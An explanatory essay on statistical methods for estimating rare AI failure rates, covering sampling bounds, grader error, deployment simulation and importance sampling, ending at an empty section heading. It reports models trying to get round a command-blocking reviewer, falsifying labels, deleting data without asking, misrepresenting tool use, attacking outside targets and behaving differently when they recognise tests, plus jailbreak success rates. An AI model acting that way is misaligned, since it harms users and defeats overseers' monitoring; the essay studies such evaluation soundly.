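# Estimating how often AI systems fail when failures are too rare to sample directly

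## What a failure rate is, and why red-team results do not give one

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one use of the system ends in a specified kind of failure, such as a chatbot giving out a recipe for a poison gas or a coding assistant writing a security hole into a program. Developers want to know this rate before they release a system, but it is hard to measure, mostly because evaluations involve far fewer queries than deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in such an evaluation, but it will occur about a thousand times in every billion queries.

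Much of the recent work on this problem concerns language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A model receives a text, called a prompt, and writes its response one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the candidates. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often.

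### Defining the rate

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a definition that works for almost any system. It needs an input distribution $D$, a model $M$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, and a yes-or-no check $C$ that returns 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is then

$$P = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,].$$

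The failure rate is the probability that the check fires when the model runs on an input drawn from $D$. If the model is itself random, the probability is over both the input and the output.

The input distribution is the specified population of inputs over which the rate holds, such as next month's user prompts. People leave this part out most easily, but without it there is no rate to estimate. Suppose someone posts a working jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) on a popular forum. The model hasn't changed, but its failure rate goes up because more users now send that prompt. Wu and Hilton care about very small probabilities partly because inputs that were extremely rare in training can become much more common afterwards, especially if an adversary picks them.

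A rollout is one complete run of the model on one input. It can be a single reply from a chatbot or a long stretch of work by an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools). An agent's input is everything it starts from, including the task, the files and the permissions.

The check needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that labels each rollout as a failure or not. The result can depend entirely on what the grader counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares two openly available models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, under several definitions of failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14%, a substantially higher share than GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS therefore looks worse than Gemma if only gibberish counts as a failure, and better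 if only missing refusals count.

### One prompt and many prompts

A model that samples its outputs at random may fail on only some attempts at the same prompt. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a prompt that asks a model to complete one line of a Python function that compares two secret tokens (in the sense of passwords). The secure completion takes the same time whatever the secrets are. The failure is a plain `==` test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The model nearly always writes the secure line but very occasionally writes the `==` test.

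The probability that one given prompt yields a failing output is the fixed-prompt failure rate, $p(x)$. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. The population failure rate is the $P$ defined above, the probability that an input drawn from the input distribution leads to a failure. The two are related in a simple way. For a use to fail on prompt $x$, that prompt has to arrive, with probability $D(x)$, and the model then has to fail on it, with probability $p(x)$. Multiplying these and adding up over all prompts gives

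$$P = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x).$$

The population rate is the average of the fixed-prompt rates, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. A small share of prompts with high failure rates can account for most of this average. If 999 prompts in every 1,000 have a fixed-prompt rate of one in ten million, and the remaining one has a rate of one in a thousand, the population rate is about 1.1 in a million. Roughly 91% of failures then come from that 0.1% of prompts.

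The stress-testing paper on GPT-OSS and Gemma predicts incidents in deployment by multiplying the mean failure rate over 90 prompts, with 9,000 generations per model, by the expected number of queries. The multiplication is valid, but a plain mean gives those 90 prompts equal weight and all other prompts none. The prediction is therefore accurate to the extent that real traffic has the same average failure rate.

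Two models can also have the same population rate, say one in a million, but fail in different ways. Model A fails on every prompt with probability one in a million. Model B fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. An evaluator could discover A's failure by running any single prompt several million times. The same test would almost certainly miss B's failure, because the chosen prompt is almost certainly a safe one, so the evaluator would need to try many different prompts. At temperature 0, ignoring hardware noise, every model is of type B, because a given prompt always produces the same output and every fixed-prompt rate is therefore either 0 or 1. Wu and Hilton study this case. Reichherzer and colleagues study the opposite one, a single prompt and a model whose output varies between runs, so a rate of one in 100,000 in their sense can't be used to estimate how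 often the model fails across users' prompts.

### Why rare failures matter at scale

If the population failure rate is $P$ and a system handles $n$ independent uses, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-P)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-P)^n \approx 1-e^{-nP}.$$

At a rate of one in a million this gives:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
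| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The first row roughly corresponds to an evaluation, and the later rows to deployment. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* illustrates the same gap with a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in the real world. The middle column matters most for failures that are merely annoying, and the last column for failures that would be unacceptable even once.

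The expected number of failures is $nP$ whether or not the uses are independent, but the chance of at least one failure depends on independence. Suppose model B's million uses consist of only 1,000 different prompts, drawn at random, each sent 1,000 times. The chance that a bad prompt is among them is only about 0.1%, but if one is, it causes a thousand failures, so the average is still one failure per million uses. When the actual prompts are known, Jones and colleagues' version of the formula is better. It gives the chance of at least one failure as $1-\prod_i(1-p(x_i))$, where $p(x_i)$ is the failure rate of the prompt in use $i$ and each use gets a fresh output.

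### What a red team measures

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find inputs on which it fails. People do it by hand, and increasingly other models do it automatically. Either way, the attackers search for failures by looking at what almost worked, changing it, and trying again. A good red team finds failures quickly. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks (or of attack goals) that succeeded.

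Suppose a red team makes 200 attacks and 40 of them succeed. It would be easy to write down "failure rate 20%", and it would be wrong. Let $a$ be the share of real uses that are attacks like these, and let $r$ be the failure rate on everything else. Then

$$P = 0.2\,a + (1-a)\,r.$$

The first term is 2 in 10,000 if one use in a thousand is such an attack, and 2 in 100 million if one in ten million is. These differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the red team's 40 successes are compatible with both. The team also has no estimate of $r$, because it did not test ordinary inputs. Even the 0.2 is unreliable, because it holds only for this team's mixture of attacks. Real attackers would send a different mixture, and a more patient team might have reached 150 out of 200 against the same model.

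In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that the number of tries can matter as much as the attacks. They re-examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods with reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first method drew 392 responses for each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one to judge. The second drew one response. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, the formula from the table above gives a chance of $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%, that at least one of 392 is harmful. The two success rates therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them could come mostly from the number of tries.

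Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, on one of the models from a different study. An earlier team had reported a success rate of 0.31 for those 160 requests with one response per request. With 50 responses per request at temperature 2.0, Chouldechova and colleagues got 0.83. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but I doubt that the difference in graders explains most of the increase.

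Developers mostly respect the distinction in their own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives results on 1,810 curated attacks that plant malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that the newer model resists these attacks better. The rate per attempt depends on how vulnerability varies across scenarios. It is about 0.6% if attempts are independent and every scenario is equally vulnerable, but 8.5% if a few scenarios always fail and the rest never do. Estimating a rate per real use would also require the share of real documents that contain such attacks. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its test sets of difficult conversations "are not representative of average production traffic."

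At least one developer has tried to convert a score on hard prompts into a rate for normal traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a test for answers that differ in harmful, stereotyped ways depending on whether the user has a typically male or female name. OpenAI chose the 600-odd prompts to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, and it divides the measured score by 10. This does address the difference in difficulty, but it applies one correction to all the prompts, and a factor that is roughly right for a common bias could be off by orders of magnitude for a rare failure.

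Red-teaming is still useful for its original purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of existence proof, because one confirmed failure shows that the failure is possible. Developers can then study and fix it. Finding a failure is a different problem from estimating its probability, and sometimes the harder one. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string. It is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces one particular string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate as about 1 in $2^{256}$ because the outputs behave like random ones.

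### The two obstacles

The alternative to searching for failures is to sample directly, drawing cases from the distribution of interest and counting the failures. OpenAI does something close to this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where a new model responds to contexts from past production conversations. Because the contexts come from real traffic, we can use the share of bad answers directly as a forecast of the rate after release, provided that users after release resemble those in the past conversations.

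But a random sample contains too few failures. Wu and Hilton note that when the true probability is well below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains no failures, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. In their password example, Reichherzer and colleagues typically saw no failures in two thousand rollouts per model, either before or after the training meant to make the code safer, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand rollouts to distinguish the two models by counting failures. Even the roughly 1.3 million conversations, across several models, that OpenAI analysed in its deployment simulations would contain only one or two examples of a one-in-a-million failure.

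Search, unlike sampling, can produce plenty of failures, but their probability is unknown. In the sum $P = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$, a red team supplies some prompts with a large $p(x)$, and an evaluator can measure $p(x)$ for each by running the model repeatedly. But the evaluator doesn't know $D(x)$, the chance that a user would send that prompt, and can't be sure that the search has found the prompts that contribute most to the sum.

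The main families of methods handle these obstacles differently. Direct sampling uses more rollouts or gives only an upper limit on the rate. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution chosen to produce more failures, then corrects for this by giving each failure an importance weight, which requires knowing the case's probability under both the original and the chosen distribution. Splitting estimates a small probability as the product of larger ones, each the probability of reaching the next in a series of increasingly severe events. Extrapolation measures failures where they are more common and extends the trend to where they are rare, as Jones and colleagues do from small sets of test queries to much larger deployments.

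## Counting failures in a random sample

Direct sampling is the simplest way to estimate a failure rate. If the evaluator runs the model once on each of $n$ randomly drawn inputs and $k$ of the rollouts fail, the estimate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. The evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internals or need to know how probable each input was, but the method can require a very large number of rollouts.

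### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose the rollouts are independent and each fails with probability $p$. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, with mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error of the estimate:

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

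Precision therefore depends on the expected number of failures, $np$. The relative error is 100% with one expected failure and 10% with 100, so an evaluator who wants a relative error of 10% needs about $100/p$ rollouts. The last column of the table gives the number of rollouts without any failures that would put a 95% upper bound on the failure rate at the value in the first column.

| Failure rate | Rollouts for 10% relative error | Failure-free rollouts for a 95% upper bound |
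|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 3 million |

Many decisions need only the order of magnitude of $p$, not 10% precision, and $10/p$ rollouts are enough to find it. They produce about ten failures, which give a 95% interval from about half to a little under twice the estimate. Since nobody knows $p$ in advance, the evaluator can keep sampling until the tenth failure appears. If that takes $n$ rollouts, the estimate is $9/(n-1)$, because stopping on a failure makes the plain ratio $10/n$ slightly too high on average.

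When a sample contains few failures, the usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate is misleading. Suppose 200,000 rollouts contain 4 failures. The estimate is 2 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, so the usual interval runs from 0 to 4 in 100,000. But the rate can't be 0, because the model did fail, and a rate a little above 4 in 100,000 would fit the data reasonably well. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, avoids both problems by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which 4 or more would have that probability. Here it runs from 0.5 to 5.1 in 100,000.

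### When the sample contains no failures

To get a 95% upper bound from a sample with no failures, we find the rate at which the chance of such a sample, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ randomly sampled rollouts contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Two thousand rollouts without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 in 670. This is approximately the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for zero failures when all of the 5% error is on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the limit to about $3.7/n$, so a report should state which version it uses.

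The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues note that seeing no failures does not mean the rate is zero, and cite a published test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming showed no misreporting in 2,800 rollouts. By the rule of three, its misreporting rate in that test could still be as high as 1 in 930.

An evaluator planning a zero-failure test should also work out how likely a good model is to pass. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 rollouts with no failures. A model with a true rate of 1 in 300,000, a third of the target, has only a 37% chance of passing. Deciding in advance to allow one failure makes such a model more likely to pass, but it raises the number of rollouts to about 474,000, because the upper bound with one failure is $4.7/n$.

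The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If the true rate were above $3/n$, fewer than 5% of samples would be clean. To say instead that the rate is below some value with 95% probability, the evaluator needs a prior, a probability distribution over the rate that expresses beliefs before the test. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which acts roughly like $a$ earlier failures and $b$ earlier successes. After $k$ failures in $n$ rollouts the parameters become $a+k$ and $b+n-k$, and the mean estimate is $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$. Three priors give very different answers after 2,000 clean rollouts:

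| Prior | Mean estimate, per million | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 500 | 1,500 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 250 | 960 |
| Informed by an earlier model, Beta(5, 1,000,000) | 5 | 9 |

In the last row, the new rollouts moved the mean estimate only from 5.00 to 4.99 per million, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the new model resembles the old one.

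OpenAI has tested roughly that assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a baseline that repeats each failure's rate under the previous model, GPT-5.2. On average, the baseline did at least as well as OpenAI's own forecasts, though the forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories. But the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses between the two models, and a small test using a prior as strong as the one in the last row would have missed that change. A previous model's record is a reasonable starting guess, but it is weak evidence that a new model is safe.

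### Ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered systems such as aircraft flight controls, where a typical target is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand machines in parallel.

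Butler and Finelli rejected the shortcut of running several separately written versions of the program and multiplying their failure rates. They argued that multiplying assumes the versions fail independently, and that confirming independence at such low rates would take the same infeasible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose we know almost nothing about a system's failure rate $\lambda$, so we use a flat prior, and the system then runs for $t$ hours without failing. Our updated distribution for $\lambda$ has density $t e^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which averages to exactly one half over that distribution. A clean record therefore supports confidence only over a future period much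 shorter than the record. Claiming more requires strong evidence from elsewhere, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify the reliability levels that safety-critical software requires.

Chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because evaluators can run millions of short rollouts in parallel. With enough budget, they can bound the failure rate at one in a million. A bound of one in a billion still requires three billion rollouts without a failure, and evaluators have to start the count again for each new model unless they have a good reason to carry over the old evidence.

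### Why repeated rollouts are not independent trials

An evaluator with 50 prompts might run each one 100 times and report 5,000 trials. These are 5,000 independent trials of the population failure rate only if every prompt has the same fixed-prompt rate. Otherwise, for $m$ randomly drawn prompts with $r$ rollouts each, the variance of the estimate has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p(x))}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]}{mr}.$$

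The first part comes from differences between prompts and the second from randomness in the model's outputs. Running each prompt more times reduces only the second part.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho = \operatorname{Var}(p(x))/[P(1-P)]$, measures how much prompts differ. It is 0 when all prompts have the same failure rate and 1 when each prompt either always fails or never does. The effective number of independent trials is

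$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mr}{1+(r-1)\rho}.$$

For 50 prompts with 100 rollouts each, the effective sample size is 5,000 if the correlation between rollouts of the same prompt is $\rho = 0$, about 460 at $\rho = 0.1$, about 100 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 50 at $\rho = 1$. At temperature 0 the correlation is 1, so the extra 99 rollouts per prompt add no information.

If no rollout fails, the data contain no information about $\rho$, so the safe option is to count prompts rather than rollouts. With 100 rollouts on each of 50 prompts and no failures, this gives an upper bound of about 6% on the population rate, a hundred times higher than the 0.06% that 5,000 independent trials would give. The 6% bound holds however the failures cluster, because a prompt is at least as likely to fail in 100 rollouts as in one. If new prompts are easy to obtain, an evaluator estimating a population rate should use a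 new prompt for each rollout.

Clusters also occur within a single long rollout. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI tests "dots", always-on agents built on that model, by sending each one 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks. No attack succeeded in 100 rollouts, which included 16,600 attack emails. Treating each attack email as an independent trial would give an upper bound of 1 in 5,500 per attack. But the trials may not be independent, because an agent that notices the first attack may be more suspicious of later ones, and one that misses an attack may be generally careless. Counting each rollout as one trial gives a 3% upper bound on the chance that an agent facing such a batch falls for at least one attack.

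Failures also cluster in time. OpenAI found that the rates of many misbehaviours varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed when a new model replaced it. Even a very large sample can miss this variation if it covers only two weeks of traffic, and the binomial standard error doesn't account for it.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed a perfect grader. A real grader has a sensitivity $s$, the share of true failures it flags, and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of acceptable rollouts it flags by mistake. Modest grading errors matter little when failures are common, but when failures are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

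If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a million rollouts contain about 10 failures. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags about 9 of them, along with about 1,000 of the 999,990 acceptable rollouts. An evaluator who counts all of these roughly 1,009 flags as failures reports a rate about 100 times too high.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests for rare diseases. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978, starts from the expected share of flags, $q = sP + f(1-P)$, and solves for the true rate:

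$$P = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Putting in $q = 0.001009$ gives $0.000009/0.899$, or 1 in 100,000. This matches the true rate only because the example uses exact expected values. In practice, the number of flags varies by about 32 from one sample to the next, and real failures contribute only 9 flags. The corrected estimate therefore has a standard error of 3.5 in 100,000, more than three times the rate itself, and is negative nearly 40% of the time.

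The correction is also extremely sensitive to $f$. If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, an evaluator who believes it is 0.09% will estimate 12 failures in 100,000, and one who believes it is 0.11% will estimate minus 10. Measuring $f$ precisely enough to estimate the failure rate to within 10% would take more than a billion rollouts already confirmed as acceptable.

A better approach is to recheck the flags with a more reliable grader, usually a person. Going through 1,009 rollouts is tedious but possible, and it leaves the 9 real failures. The evaluator then also checks $c$ rollouts drawn at random from the $u$ unflagged ones, to look for failures that the grader missed. The combined estimate is

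$$\hat{P} = \frac{\text{confirmed flags}}{n} + \frac{u}{n}\times\frac{\text{failures found among the } c}{c}.$$

This estimate is unbiased if the checkers make no mistakes, but its second term is very noisy. In the example, only one failure remains among the 998,991 unflagged rollouts, so a check of 1,000 of them will almost certainly find nothing. That result only bounds the rate of missed failures at about 3 in 1,000. If the check does find the failure, the estimate jumps from 9 to about 1,000 per million. The random check is still worth doing because it would expose a grader that overlooks a common kind of failure, though it can't show that the grader catches nearly all of the rare ones.

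Two methods give a better estimate. One is to check more of the rollouts that the grader found suspicious but didn't flag, record how likely each was to be selected, and weight the results accordingly. The other is to measure the grader's sensitivity on known failures and divide the number of confirmed failures by it, which in this example turns 9 into 10. OpenAI did something similar for Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands by its coding agents. It edited real agent transcripts so that an action became forbidden, made 30 of these for each of six categories, and measured how many the reviewer rejected. If the true share is around 90%, 30 cases measure it to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error), which is accurate enough for most purposes. However, natural failures may be harder to spot than edited ones.

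Reviewing only the flagged cases can lower a failure count but never raise it. When OpenAI ran some of its Astra tests with longer time limits, the graders flagged one attempt to get round Auto-review and one attack on a planted decoy target. Manual review found that both were false positives, so both counts returned to zero. The correction was sensible, but the counts would still leave out any failures the graders overlooked.

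### Deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, the best-documented attempt to count failures in realistic traffic before a release. OpenAI samples user messages uniformly from recent conversations with an existing model, deletes everything after each sampled message, and has the new model write the next response. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language-model grader then counts each known kind. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real responses from the new model and compares the rates.

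The sample covers only part of ChatGPT use. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also simulated only one response per conversation, so a failure that develops over many turns with the new model could go uncounted.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the deployments it studied. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. This test was imperfect because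 OpenAI improved the simulation after the model's release, although before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because at the observed rate even 100,000 simulated responses would contain about 35 cases. To find the cause, OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations, so that only the software environment differed. Most of the largest errors remained. OpenAI estimates that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

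This is encouraging, since engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. Agents make it harder, because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools that change over time, and running an unreleased agent on the live versions could cause the harm being studied. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original transcript, the code and records of past tool use, a judge trying to identify the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

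Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's private logs, but they can use public conversations instead. Estimates from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, collected in 2023–24, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work for failures much rarer than those OpenAI tracked.

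OpenAI says it can't expect deployment simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the method loses resolution when events are rare enough. OpenAI suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance, but its published forecasts use uniform samples.

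Detecting a new kind of failure takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI assumed that its audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 production responses. It allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. A kind that occurs in about 1 in 35,000 responses has that chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For a single known failure and a perfect grader, the rule of three would have given 1 in 230,000. Even the weaker figure depends on the audit catching every pattern with ten examples, and OpenAI's evidence for this is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, that the audit would have caught.

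### Counts in system cards

Developers' system cards now contain many counts, which vary a lot in how strong a conclusion they can support. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 card, in which a monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. If the prompts are independent, these flags, about 170 in total, give a relative standard error of 8%. The count precisely measures how often the monitor flags responses to synthetic prompts, which may differ from how often o1 deceives users.

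The card for GPT-6 Astra includes several failure rates of zero, one of which is the 0.0% that Reichherzer and colleagues quote as an example of counting by brute force. In this test, Auto-review refuses an agent's request, and any attempt to get round the refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 5% of rollouts at maximum reasoning effort and Astra in none. A hundred independent rollouts without a failure would be enough to show that Astra is better than Sol, because a model with a 5% failure rate would have only a 0.6% chance of matching that result. But they would only put an upper bound of 3% on Astra's own failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 rollouts without a failure, on a comparable number of different tasks.

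For other zeros in the card, the rule of three gives these bounds, assuming that the cases are independent and the graders miss nothing:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Observed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Agents given misleading hints | 0 of 151 tasks | 2% |
| Agents sent batches of attack emails | 0 of 100 rollouts | 3% |
| False labels after a warning that they cause harm | 0 of 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
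| Most severe misalignment, simulated coding work | 0 of 54,218 tasks | 0.006% |

OpenAI prints the first result as 0.00%, which suggests a precision of about 1 in 10,000, but 151 tasks are too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 50. The third row comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and covers a single simulated research task, so its 20,000 runs are much better evidence about that scenario than about Astra in general. Without the warning, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo had found 36 falsifications in only 100 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, but with 100 runs of Astra it would have had an 84% chance of finding none.

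The last row is from a deployment simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. A monitor also flagged 34 of Astra's tasks for the next level of severity, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's. The difference of 39 is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A better explanation could be that the monitor missed more of Astra's failures. OpenAI judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's failures but only 45% of Astra's, equal failure rates would produce about the same halving of flags. No direct evidence shows that the monitor's sensitivity fell that far, but the comparison needs a separate sensitivity estimate for each model.

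False positives can also inflate the absolute rate. The 34 flags amount to 0.063% of tasks, so a false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for about 27 of them.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Let $w$ be the share of test rollouts in which it does, $p_t$ its failure rate in those rollouts and $p_d$ its failure rate in the rest. The count then estimates

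$$w\,p_t + (1-w)\,p_d.$$

If a model recognises that it is being tested in a fraction $w$ of rollouts and never fails in those, the measured failure rate is too low by a factor of $1/(1-w)$, provided that recognition is unrelated to how likely the model would otherwise be to fail. The measured rate is half the true rate when $w$ is 50%, and a hundredth of it when $w$ is 99%. A larger sample doesn't correct this bias, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

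Many tests are very easy to recognise. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use, labelled as tests 98.9–100% of those from conventional evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. The low rate for simulated deployments is a strong argument for sampling real contexts. A model that can spot tests when asked may not look for them unprompted or change its behaviour when it finds one. However, in the simulated coding work, the possibility of a test came up in Astra's own reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

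When OpenAI discarded those rollouts and counted again, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that suspicion the model wrote down explains Astra's advantage, but it can't rule out suspicion the model never wrote down. Discarding rollouts also changes the input distribution, because the discarded tasks may be the ones where a serious failure was most likely. If a model recognises exactly the situations in which it would otherwise fail, the true failure rate could exceed the measured one by far more than a factor of $1/(1-w)$.

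The bias can also inflate the failure count, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may take risks it would avoid in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated security exercises, and that its reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated. The Institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo does not treat its low failure counts as substantial evidence that Astra is aligned or misaligned, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for testing.

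## Reweighting failures found by search

A search produces failures far more often than real use does. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure less weight the more the search raised its probability. If the search makes a case twice as likely as it is in real use, a failure on that case counts half as much. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities back to work on nuclear shielding in 1950.

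### The identity behind the method

Statisticians usually write $p$ for the original density and $q$ for the proposal density. So $p(x)$ now means the probability of case $x$ in real use, which was $D(x)$ earlier, and $f(x)$ means the probability that the case fails. A case can be an input, an output or a whole rollout. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by $q(x)$ gives

$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

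The left-hand sum is the average of $f$ over cases drawn from $p$. The right-hand sum is the average of $w f$ over cases drawn from $q$, where $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. In short, $\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \mathbb{E}_q[w f]$. The evaluator therefore draws $n$ cases from $q$, runs the model on each, and calculates

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ failed and 0 if it didn't.

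This estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is positive for every failure that can occur under $p$, because the evaluator can't count a failure that $q$ never produces. The evaluator also has to know $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for every failure in the sample, but not for the other rollouts, which add nothing to the sum. A driving simulator can supply both densities, but $p(x)$ is usually unknown for user prompts. With a human red team, $q(x)$ is unknown too, since nobody can say how likely a person was to think of a particular attack.

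The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 f] - P^2\right) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_p[w f] - P^2\right).$$

The second form shows that the estimate is noisy when $q$ too rarely produces failures that are fairly common in real use, because those failures then have large weights.

If each case either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal is $p$ restricted to the failures, $q^*(x) = p(x)f(x)/P$. Every draw is then a failure with weight exactly $P$, so one draw gives the right answer. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this proposal perfect but unattainable. Its formula contains $P$, the number we are trying to estimate, and sampling from it would require knowing every failure and its probability. It is still a useful target because it shows that a good proposal produces the same mixture of failures as real use, only more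 often.

### An example with two regions

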